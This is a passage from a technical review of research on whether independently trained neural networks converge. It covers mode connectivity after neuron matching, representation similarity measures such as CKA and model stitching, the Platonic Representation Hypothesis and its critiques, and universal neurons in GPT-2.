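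In this setting, runs whose barrier vanishes also converge in a strong sense. At infinite width, a network's output depends only on the distribution of its neurons, so both runs compute the same function. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly states that an infinitely wide network has no randomness in its initialization.

Small samples from one distribution can differ a lot, so the theory allows real differences between narrow networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) suggests that such differences exist, because its search found no reordering that removed the barriers between narrow networks, but a failed search can't prove this.

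### How much width the proofs require

The sampling argument needs very wide networks when there are many inputs. If we scatter N points in a square with sides of length 1, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 1/√N away. In d dimensions the distance is about N^(−1/d), so finding partners within a distance ε takes about ε^(−d) points. Ferbach and colleagues obtain this rate for untrained networks with one hidden layer and d inputs. The earlier proof by Entezari and colleagues required ε^(−(2d+4)). With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the earlier proof requires 10²⁴ neurons and the newer one 10¹⁰. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the newer rate still requires 10⁷⁸⁴.

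For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues assume that the neurons in each layer have independent weights, which is true before training but only an assumption for trained deep networks. The required width then grows very quickly with depth, because the width needed in one layer becomes the exponent for the next. With five inputs and ε = 0.1, the first hidden layer needs about 100,000 neurons and the second about 10 to the power of 100,000.

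Ferbach and colleagues show that if m neurons with n inputs have independent weights spread in all directions, the squared error of even the best pairing shrinks no faster than m^(−2/n). A sharper proof would therefore not explain why real networks connect at far smaller widths than this rate implies. Their weights must have some structure that the independent-weights model lacks.

Ferbach and colleagues suggest that training concentrates the weights near a small number of directions. If a layer's weights lie close to a k-dimensional space, k replaces the much larger number in the exponent. Under a further assumption about how activations grow, the required widths no longer compound from layer to layer.

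They tested the idea on MNIST perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained with SGD at step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1. Runs with a higher effective dimension generally had higher barriers after matching, although the pattern was less clear at the largest step size. It was also less clear with Adam, and they did not report those results. The correlation supports the explanation but doesn't show that effective dimension causes the higher barriers, because changing the step size also changes many other properties of a network.

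*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) analyses a task with a simple structure, in which a two-layer ReLU network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network (the teacher). For wide students, the barrier after matching falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the student's width, so quadrupling the width halves the barrier. This holds however many inputs the network takes.

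A simplified example, which is not their proof, shows how such a rate can arise. Suppose each student neuron copies one of the teacher's few neurons, chosen at random. Two students then differ only in how many copies of each teacher neuron they contain, and these counts typically differ by about √m. The other neurons have exact partners, so the mismatched share is about √m/m, or 1/√m.

At smaller widths, Zhan and colleagues find that the barrier follows a double descent as width grows, falling, rising to a peak and then falling again. Entezari and colleagues had seen a similar peak in unmatched networks, at about the width where a network can just fit its training data. The students' sparsity changes abruptly as the step size increases, and Zhan and colleagues also study how the preference for sparse solutions affects the barrier.

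### High barriers between equivalent networks

Two linear networks can compute the same function and still have an arbitrarily high barrier between them. For example, suppose a network has one hidden neuron and multiplies its input x by u and then by v. It outputs x when u = v = 1, and also when u = 100 and v = 0.01. Halfway between these settings, u = 50.5 and v = 0.505, so the output is about 25.5x. If the second network instead has u = 1,000 and v = 0.001, the midpoint output is about 250x, and it keeps growing with larger u and correspondingly smaller v. Reordering neurons can't lower this barrier, because each network has only one hidden neuron.

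A curved path avoids the problem. If u grows from 1 to 100 while v always equals 1/u, the output stays at x. Zhao and colleagues (2025) derived explicit curves from continuous symmetries of this kind, according to the literature review in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026). The 2026 paper also proves a theorem about barriers in shallow networks, but does not claim that the low-loss paths are straight.

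ReLU networks have the same freedom for positive scaling factors. Entezari and colleagues left it out of their conjecture because SGD tends to balance the sizes of the weights, which makes very lopsided solutions unlikely. The sampling proofs also avoid the problem, since both networks' weights follow the same distribution.

### What happens inside the averaged network

The sampling proofs predict that matched neurons become nearly identical, but in trained networks they are only moderately similar. Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed a weaker condition, layerwise linear feature connectivity, which requires every layer's activations in a mixed network to equal the same mixture of the two original networks' activations. Since this includes the output layer, mixing the weights is equivalent to mixing the outputs, so there is no barrier for any convex loss.

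Ito and colleagues set out the two conditions that Zhou and colleagues found sufficient. To see how they work, let z_A and z_B be the activations that enter a layer in the two networks, and let W_A and W_B be the layer's weights. If the averaged network has behaved as required so far, the layer receives ½(z_A + z_B) and computes

¼(W_A z_A + W_A z_B + W_B z_A + W_B z_B).

The result should be ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B). It is, provided that the crossed terms add up to the same as the uncrossed ones:

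W_A z_B + W_B z_A = W_A z_A + W_B z_B.

This is the first condition, called commutativity. The second is that applying ReLU to the average gives the same result as averaging after ReLU, which holds for any neuron whose inputs have the same sign in both networks. If both conditions hold in every layer, the argument applies at each layer up to the output.

Commutativity is equivalent to (W_A − W_B)(z_A − z_B) = 0, so it holds if the weights are equal. Ito and colleagues, following Zhou and colleagues, take this as the reason that weight matching works, since it brings the weights closer together. But the 2024 analysis by Ito, Yamada and Kumagai showed that weight matching hardly shortens the distance between two ResNet-20 networks. Commutativity can still hold when the weights are far apart, as long as W_A − W_B maps the difference between the activations to zero.

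For example, suppose a neuron has incoming weights (1, 5) in network A and (1, −5) in network B, and the second input is always zero. If the activations are (2, 0) in A and (3, 0) in B, the uncrossed terms sum to 2 + 3 = 5 and the crossed terms to 3 + 2 = 5. The difference between the second weights has no effect. This fits the 2024 finding that weight matching mainly aligns the directions in which a layer stretches its inputs most.

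Ferbach and colleagues provide further support with a variant of weight matching that emphasizes differences in directions that the activations use. This variant consistently beat ordinary weight matching on their MNIST perceptrons trained with SGD.

### Averaging without matching

Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between unmatched shallow networks eventually shrink as the networks get wider. For perceptrons with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the barrier was about 0.02 on MNIST and 0.49 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.9 for VGG-16 on both. The shrinking barriers were an early sign that width alone can connect independent runs by a straight path, which Ito and colleagues later believed they were the first to show.

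*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* also reports that unmatched barriers fall with width. Barriers after matching might do the same because wider networks have more similar neurons, or because averaging becomes easier even if the neurons are no more alike. The paper considers both explanations, and its results favour the second.

The sampling theorems imply that neurons should have closer matches in wider networks, but the improvement can be tiny. With weights spread over 784 dimensions, making a layer 32 times wider brings matches only about 0.4% closer. Unless the weights occupy far fewer dimensions, sampling can't explain why barriers fall so quickly with width in practice.

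Ito and colleagues explain this effect by idle neurons, which leave room even for two networks that compute different functions. Suppose two networks, each with three hidden neurons, learn to output x from training data that contain only positive numbers. Network A has input weights (1, −1, 0) and output weights (1, 1, 0), so it computes |x|. Network B has input weights (0, 0, 1) and output weights (0, 0, 1), so it computes relu(x). Both fit the training data perfectly, but they give different outputs for every negative number.

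Averaging the two networks' weights gives a network that outputs ¼|x| + ¼relu(x), which is half the average of their outputs. Doubling this output makes it correct on all the training data. Apart from this change of scale, the two networks have no barrier between them, although they share no active neurons and compute different functions.

With more layers, the scale shrinks further. If λ is A's share of the mixture, Ito and colleagues show that layer ℓ of the mixed network produces

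λ^ℓ × (A's activations) + (1 − λ)^ℓ × (B's activations).

They call this layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity. It follows if ReLU acts separately on the two networks' signals, as in Zhou and colleagues' account, and if neither network's weights respond to the other's activations, so that W_A z_B and W_B z_A are both zero. Each layer then passes on both signals separately, scaling one by another factor of λ and the other by another factor of 1 − λ. The theorem ignores biases, which Ito and colleagues consider negligible in networks with batch normalization.

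This mechanism requires the opposite of commutativity. Two identical networks would respond fully to each other's activations, but networks averaged through this mechanism must not respond to each other's activations at all. The unmatched networks of Ito and colleagues hardly did, and commutativity failed almost everywhere beyond the input layer. At the largest widths, the averaged network's outputs were nearly proportional to an ensemble's.

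They also explain why ReLU interferes so little. For two long vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers, adding before ReLU and adding after it give results with a cosine similarity of about 0.93, where 1 would mean the same direction. The wide networks had a higher similarity, so high dimension alone does not explain it. The small overlap between their active neurons can account for the rest.

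### Limits of the ensemble explanation

One alternative explanation is that very wide networks tolerate any change to their weights. Ito and colleagues tested this by moving a trained network in a random direction, by the same distance that separated it from a second trained network. With a modest increase in width, the move hardly affected the network's accuracy.

They argue that such tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't predict that signals get weaker with depth or that the outputs need rescaling. A random change also left the hidden activations mostly unchanged, while those of the second trained network followed a different pattern. Even so, low loss along a straight line is less impressive at these widths, because the control, a line to a random point at the same distance, also has low loss.

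The effect also depends on the training recipe. In the main experiments, averaging convolutional networks without matching required a strong penalty on large weights, which normally encourages networks to use fewer directions. But Ito and colleagues report in an appendix that weaker penalties give smaller barriers in sufficiently wide networks, which is hard to reconcile with the main experiments. With Sophia, an optimizer that also uses information about the curvature of the loss, barriers stayed clearly above zero for every network except the MNIST perceptron. They did not retune the other settings for Sophia, so a different recipe might have removed these barriers.

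### Neurons with fixed roles

Unmatched networks can also connect because the same neuron learns the same feature in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues call this neuron identifiability in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026). It doesn't happen in ordinary perceptrons, where the neurons in a layer are interchangeable and the random starting weights determine which neuron learns which feature. Bürgin and colleagues study networks whose designers have made the neurons different from one another, for example by deleting some connections or fixing some weights at random values that are the same in every run.

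The theory compares how large different neurons' trainable weights must be to compute a given feature. Training tends to favour small weights, so a feature should usually end up in a neuron that can compute it with small weights.

In one of their examples, the data contain two signals. The first appears at full strength in input 1 and at strength ε in input 2. The second appears at full strength in input 3 and at strength ε in input 4. Neuron 1 is connected only to inputs 1 and 4, and neuron 2 only to inputs 2 and 3. If ε is 0.1, neuron 1 needs weights ten times as large to read the second signal as to read the first, so the two neurons have clear roles. If ε is 1, either neuron can read either signal with weights of the same size. The neurons are then interchangeable in practice, although their connections differ.

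Bürgin and colleagues also found in experiments that giving neurons different connections is not enough. When they only deleted connections, perceptrons trained on MNIST still had a high barrier unless their neurons were matched. Large fixed weights lowered the barrier without matching. With these weights, the existing order of the neurons scored nearly as well in activation matching as the best order, while random orders scored much worse. But in the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues, random shuffling did no harm.

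How well networks can be averaged also depends on how many dimensions the data vary in. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons and large fixed weights on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 dimensions. Averaging two unmatched networks lowered accuracy by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points, respectively (mean of two pairs). When the data vary in only a few dimensions, the fixed parts of many neurons respond almost alike, so these neurons can swap features with little effect on performance.

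Bürgin and colleagues also prove that averaging works when the fixed weights dominate. Suppose the trainable part of each neuron's input is at most a fraction β of the fixed part. ReLU causes an error only if a neuron's input has different signs in the two networks. For normally distributed inputs, this happens with probability roughly β, and the error is then of size β. The mean squared error is therefore about β³, and its square root about β^(3/2).

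Such networks learn less because of their fixed roles. If random fixed weights dominate, the network can only slightly adjust features it already has, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that it can't approximate some functions well. Easy averaging in these networks is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the features are free to change.

### Telling shared neurons from spare room

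The two explanations of a low barrier predict different results in several tests. The predictions in the table are for a matched pair of networks, and those for the mixture and signal strength also assume four layers of weights without normalization.

| Test | Paired neurons do the same job | The average holds both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier after random shuffling | High | Low |
| Neurons active in both networks | Many | Few |
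| Response of one network's weights to the other's activations | Strong | Almost none |
| Influence of A and B on the output when A's share is 75% | 3 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Signal strength at the midpoint | Mostly kept | Halved at every layer |
| Retraining B with only the connections that pruning kept in A | Works | Fails |

Signal strength alone is an unreliable test, because averaging partly matched neurons also weakens the signal. The other tests mostly suggest that the networks Ainsworth and colleagues connected share neurons. Those networks averaged badly before matching, so they did not simply have room for both sets of active neurons. Weight matching also tends to make active neurons overlap, because it pairs neurons with similar weights. When Ito and colleagues applied it to their very wide networks, most of the active neurons in the two networks coincided. Sharma and colleagues' pruning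 experiment also suggests that matched VGG-16 networks share neurons.

Measuring the overlap after a search guided by the loss would show whether the search had merely matched one network's active neurons with the other's idle ones.

Two networks can have identical hidden neurons and still compute different functions. For example, networks A and B could each have two hidden ReLU neurons with input weights 1 and −1, with output weights (1, 1) in A and (1, 0) in B. Then A computes |x| and B computes relu(x). If the training data contain only positive numbers, every weighted average of the two networks outputs x on that data, so the barrier is zero. But at x = −1, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

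## Similarity of internal representations across runs and architectures

Neuron matching requires two networks whose layers correspond and usually have the same width. A convolutional layer with 64 channels and a transformer layer with 512 entries have no obvious pairs to match. To compare such layers, researchers look at how similarly each layer represents different inputs. For example, if one network gives two photographs of dogs similar activations and a truck very different ones, they check whether the other network does the same.

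### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what became a standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same n inputs through both networks and record one layer's activations in a table, X for the first network and Y for the second, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

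CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same number comes from taking the inner product of every pair of inputs within each network, which gives two n × n tables, and then calculating the cosine similarity of those tables. Their size depends only on the number of inputs, so the layers can have different widths. The score runs from 0 to 1.

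Here are the activations of four small networks on three inputs.

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | (2, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (0.2, −1.4) | (−1, −1) | −1 |

B's activations are A's rotated by about 53 degrees. No neuron in B responds like a neuron in A, but the inner products between inputs' activations are the same in both, so CKA is exactly 1. For example, the inner product for inputs 1 and 2 is −2 in A and 1.2 × (−1.4) + 1.6 × (−0.2) = −2 in B.

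The other two networks show that CKA can be high even when networks represent the inputs differently. Input 1 differs most from the others in A, while input 2 does in C, but CKA between A and C is still 0.7. D has a single neuron that responds identically to inputs 2 and 3, yet its CKA with A is 0.95.

CKA is unaffected by rotations, reorderings and uniform rescaling, but it changes if some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure with this sensitivity. They prove that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish layers with at least as many neurons as input examples, provided the activations use all the available dimensions. They also argue that how much activations vary along a direction carries information, because the directions with the most variation are similar from run to run.

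To test CKA, they trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different initializations. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks, which should be the one at the same depth. CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time. Several versions of canonical correlation analysis, an older approach that largely ignores the size of directions, had accuracies between 1.4% and 15.1%. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers.

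Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar representations, with CKA approaching 1, and that early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later ones. The early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were much more similar to each other than to those of untrained networks. Layers also corresponded across architectures, and the layers added to make a network deeper seemed to fall between the original ones.

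But architecture matters in some cases. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three tasks. Their scores on both CKA and a version of canonical correlation clustered by architecture.

Network D scores so highly because CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. A's first neuron varies much more than its second, so losing the second lowers the score only slightly. Trained networks show the same effect. Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks mainly shared the directions along which their activations varied most. In the 64-unit last hidden layer, the networks shared only about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high score is therefore weak evidence that networks share the smaller directions,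 which a network may still rely on for unusual inputs.

### Joining two networks together

Stitching is a more practical test, because it checks whether one network can work with another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied it to independent runs. They freeze two trained networks, A and B, and connect the lower layers of B to the upper layers of A through one new layer, s. The stitched network computes

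A_upper(s(B_lower(x))).

They train only the new layer, s. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus A's error. The new layer has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task by itself. In convolutional networks, it only mixes the channels linearly at each position in the image. Bansal and colleagues checked that this was simple enough by stitching in an untrained network, which gave a high penalty, especially at later layers.

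They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, using several convolutional designs and a Vision Transformer. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, and the results were similar for networks trained on separate sets of images. They then stitched ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with labels to ResNet-50s whose layers, except the last, were trained without labels, and the penalty was at most about 5 points. These results are consistent with Ainsworth and colleagues' suggestion that a linear transformation relates the layers of independent runs, at least for the information that the upper layers use.

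CKA can give very different results from stitching on the same networks. For two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, one with labels and one largely without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. One reason is that CKA measures everything in a layer, whether or not the network uses it. Adding 1,000 random numbers to each input's activations would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could discard them.

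Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. When Bansal and colleagues connected the lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images to the upper layers of one trained on 10,000, the stitched network was more accurate than the second network on its own. The extra data had evidently improved the representation without making it incompatible with the second network's upper layers.

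But a stitched network can be accurate even when the two original networks represent inputs differently. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected layers at very different depths in small ResNets. The stitched network could still be highly accurate if the layer from the first network came later than the one it replaced in the second. They suspect that the stitching layer finds a representation that works for the upper layers but differs from the one they normally receive. For example, if a late layer separates cats from dogs, the stitching layer could turn "cat" into any pattern that the second network labels as a cat, including patterns that no photograph would produce there. A low penalty is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears, even when the layers are at the same depth.

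### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes, much more broadly, that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and even on different kinds of input, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

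Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they find the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each network and count how many appear on both lists:

overlap = the average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

A score of 1 means the lists are always the same. The measure doesn't capture how far away the neighbours are, or how the network arranges inputs that are far apart.

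They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, with k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did. The models covered several architectures, but 49 were ResNet-18s trained on 49 different datasets, some synthetic. The result therefore reflects differences in training data as well as competence.

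"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. It measured how often images that a vision model represented similarly had captions that a language model also represented similarly. For each pair of models, it reported the highest overlap between a layer of one and a layer of the other. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better at common-sense reasoning and school mathematics.

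However, the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for any single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from complete agreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

The result also depended on how they measured similarity. They represented each caption by the average of its tokens' activations, because using only the last token gave no strong sign of agreement. When they first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and counts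 this against the hypothesis.

### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for this convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this preference gets stronger as models grow.

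These explanations have different implications for the random-program picture. If the tasks rule out nearly every representation but one, a random draw from the successful programs would usually give similar representations. Only the third explanation requires training to be biased toward some successful solutions over others, so similar representations are not enough to show this bias.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which convergence follows mathematically. This world consists of separate events, and each kind of observation, such as a picture or a word, corresponds to exactly one event. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from randomly chosen pairs. In the best solution, the inner product of two observations' representations equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

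PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. Pictures and words correspond to the same events, so they have the same PMIs, and networks trained on either end up with the same table of inner products. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues calculated how often pairs of colours appear near each other in CIFAR-10 images. The resulting map of colours roughly resembled both human perception and the maps they obtained from language models.

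Real observations don't correspond neatly to events. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. In support of this limit, they found that longer, more detailed captions increased the overlap between language and vision models. They add that specialized systems may not converge and that robotics does not yet show the same trend. Some of the similarity may come from researchers' shared preferences and hardware rather than the world.

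*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the embeddings of different models correspond but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that the probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

### Translation without paired examples

A text embedding is a list of numbers that summarizes a passage, which search engines, for instance, can use to find passages with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate one model's embeddings into another's without having both models' embeddings of any passage. They propose a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis, that models with the same objective and the same kind of input have representations similar enough for a network to learn this translation.

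Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks that convert each model's embeddings into a shared space and back out into either model's space. Several requirements guide the training:

- Another network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the inner products between embeddings.

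Jha and colleagues trained each translator on one million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. The table gives the percentage of new embeddings whose translations were closer to the correct target than to any other candidate. The first three rows cover text models built on different base models, and each range shows the worst and best pairs. There were 8,192 candidates, or 800 for the tweets.

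| Test | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 82–100 |
| Tweets | 53–100 |
| Medical records | 1–60 |
| From text models to CLIP, trained on images and text | 0–35 |
| From CLIP to text models | 0–72 |

Without translation, almost none of the matches in the first row were correct, whereas embeddings from models built on the same base model, BERT, already matched at least 99% of the time. The first row is therefore the best evidence for the stronger hypothesis. It suggests that the overall arrangement of the embeddings is distinctive enough to reveal which parts of the two spaces correspond.

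The cosine similarity between translated and correct embeddings is less informative than the number of correct matches. For one pair of models, vec2vec's translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct embeddings, but a baseline that hardly ever found the right match scored 0.85.

Training the translators was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. In a test on one pair of models, removing any of the main components reduced the correct matches to about zero. Both sets of training passages came from the same collection, and accuracy fell sharply on medical records. This suggests that the translators capture the arrangement of familiar text better than they capture a correspondence that holds for all text.

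### Correcting for chance

Unrelated representations can have a high CKA. In the three-input example, suppose we randomly shuffle which input each row of A's activations belongs to. CKA with the original is 1 for two of the six possible orders and 0.7 for the other four, so the average is 0.8, even though the shuffled rows have no systematic connection to the inputs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this problem grows with a layer's width relative to the number of inputs. For two layers of d neurons with independent random activations, CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs. Real activations usually vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but wider models can still seem more similar just because they are wider. Nearest-neighbour overlap largely avoids this,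 since its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width.

Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model many times. They use the same shuffle for all its layers and record the highest score each time. The threshold t is the score that only 5% of the results exceed, and the corrected score is

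(observed score − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if the observed score is below t. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.17.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the set-up of Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language models' ability before and after the correction. Procrustes distance compares two representations after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

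| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between neighbours or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The corrected correlation for CKA is still above zero, so some evidence for overall convergence remains, though it is much weaker. They found the same pattern between language models and video models, although the smaller video models showed little convergence.

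*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that either of two differences between the measures could explain the results of this comparison. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and disregards distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that disregards distances. For each model, it connects all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the single network of links with the smallest total length, and then counts how many links two models share.

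After the same correction, more capable models shared more of these links and more neighbours. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the scores fell, and the trend flattened as the requirement became stricter. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those inputs are.

The tree is partly a local measure, though. It always includes the link between an input and its nearest neighbour (assuming no ties), and such links make up at least half of it. Some of the agreement between trees is therefore agreement about nearest neighbours again. The strictest distance tests also penalise small differences heavily. At the middle of their three settings, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's contribution by almost two thirds.

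The Platonic hypothesis is stronger than either result supports. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange standards of agreement in a lattice, a partial order from weaker to stronger. The hypothesis is that models agree by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it comes from nearest-neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest. Two models with identical distances must have identical neighbours, but their distances can be very different even when their neighbours are the same.

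These corrections mostly concern how similarity changes with scale in models of different kinds. They weaken the evidence from independent runs of one architecture less. Chance similarity can't easily explain why CKA matched layers at the same depth 99.3% of the time, or why trained networks resembled each other much more than untrained ones. The finding that wider networks are more similar is more open to doubt, because width itself can raise CKA. Stitching avoids this problem because it doesn't use a similarity score, but it has the weakness that Hernandez and colleagues found.

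### The same representation, used differently

Two networks can have a perfect similarity score and still use their representations differently. In the coloured-shapes example, both networks record colour and shape, but one classifies by colour and the other by shape. If their hidden layers are identical, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are both 1. Stitching also incurs no penalty, because either output layer classifies ordinary examples correctly.

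Similarity measures can also miss differences in what networks represent. If colour and shape always go together in the training data, a network that records only colour and one that records only shape can have exactly the same activations, and therefore a CKA of 1. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this kind of difficulty to the disjunction problem in philosophy, which is how to decide whether a state represents one thing or any of several things that could produce it. It argues that the methods used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve this problem, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining what a system uses its representations for.

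Testing the networks on objects with the colours swapped would distinguish the one that records only colour from the one that records only shape, because their activations would now differ. The hidden layers of the two networks that record both properties would still match on every object, so only their outputs, or the connections leading to those outputs, would show which property each one uses.

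## Neurons, features and circuits that recur across runs

Researchers look for the same neuron, feature or circuit in several networks to find out which parts the networks have in common. Similarity scores for whole layers don't show this.

### Pairing neurons by their responses

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, on ImageNet from different random starts. Their accuracies ranged only from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues then ran the same images through two of the networks and correlated the activations of each channel in one with those of every channel in the same layer of the other.

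They paired the channels once with a separate partner for each, as in activation matching, and once with several channels allowed to share a partner. The two methods agreed on most channels, particularly those with strongly correlated partners. The table shows how many channels in the first network had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Channels | Without a partner |
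|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, correlations ranged from near 1 for the best pairs of channels to near 0.3 for the worst. Some channels therefore recur almost exactly, but most of those in the middle of the network do not.

A channel can lack a close partner in a second network even when that network has the same information. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six channels to represent faces and another five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth channel with an almost unrelated one, although both networks represent faces equally well.

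To look for such group matches, they predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of the other's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, the average squared error was 0.170 without the penalty. It rose to 0.235 when each prediction used about 4.7 channels on average, and to 0.517 under the strongest penalty. A few channels therefore carried most of the useful information. In the second layer, predictions from about 2.5 channels were nearly as accurate as those from all 256, with errors of 0.392 and 0.372.

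From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. Later stitching experiments by Bansal and colleagues make it unlikely that these layers have little in common. But a stitching layer only has to pass on what the upper layers use, whereas Li and colleagues tried to predict every channel.

### Universal neurons in language models

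In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that the same features and circuits form in different networks. The last claim became known as the universality hypothesis. The early examples came from image classifiers and included neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. If the hypothesis holds, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of each new network, rather than having to study each one from scratch.

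Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested the claim on single neurons. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, and recorded every feed-forward neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron i in the first model, they calculated

excess correlation = the average over the other four models of (highest correlation of i with any neuron − highest correlation of i with any entry of a randomly rotated layer).

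The rotated layer contains the same information as the original but mixes the neurons together. Subtracting the rotated layer's score removes similarity that comes from the layer as a whole, or from searching through thousands of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, the amount left after this subtraction, was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one other run usually had one in all the others, so the universal neurons form a fairly definite group.

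Many of them had roles that a person can describe:

- Some respond to a single word or part of a word. Alphabet neurons respond to one letter and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one universal neuron of this kind.
- Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine.
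- In later layers, prediction neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and suppression neurons lower it.
- A few neurons change how confident the model is while hardly changing the order of its guesses. Others can effectively switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token, which carries almost no information.

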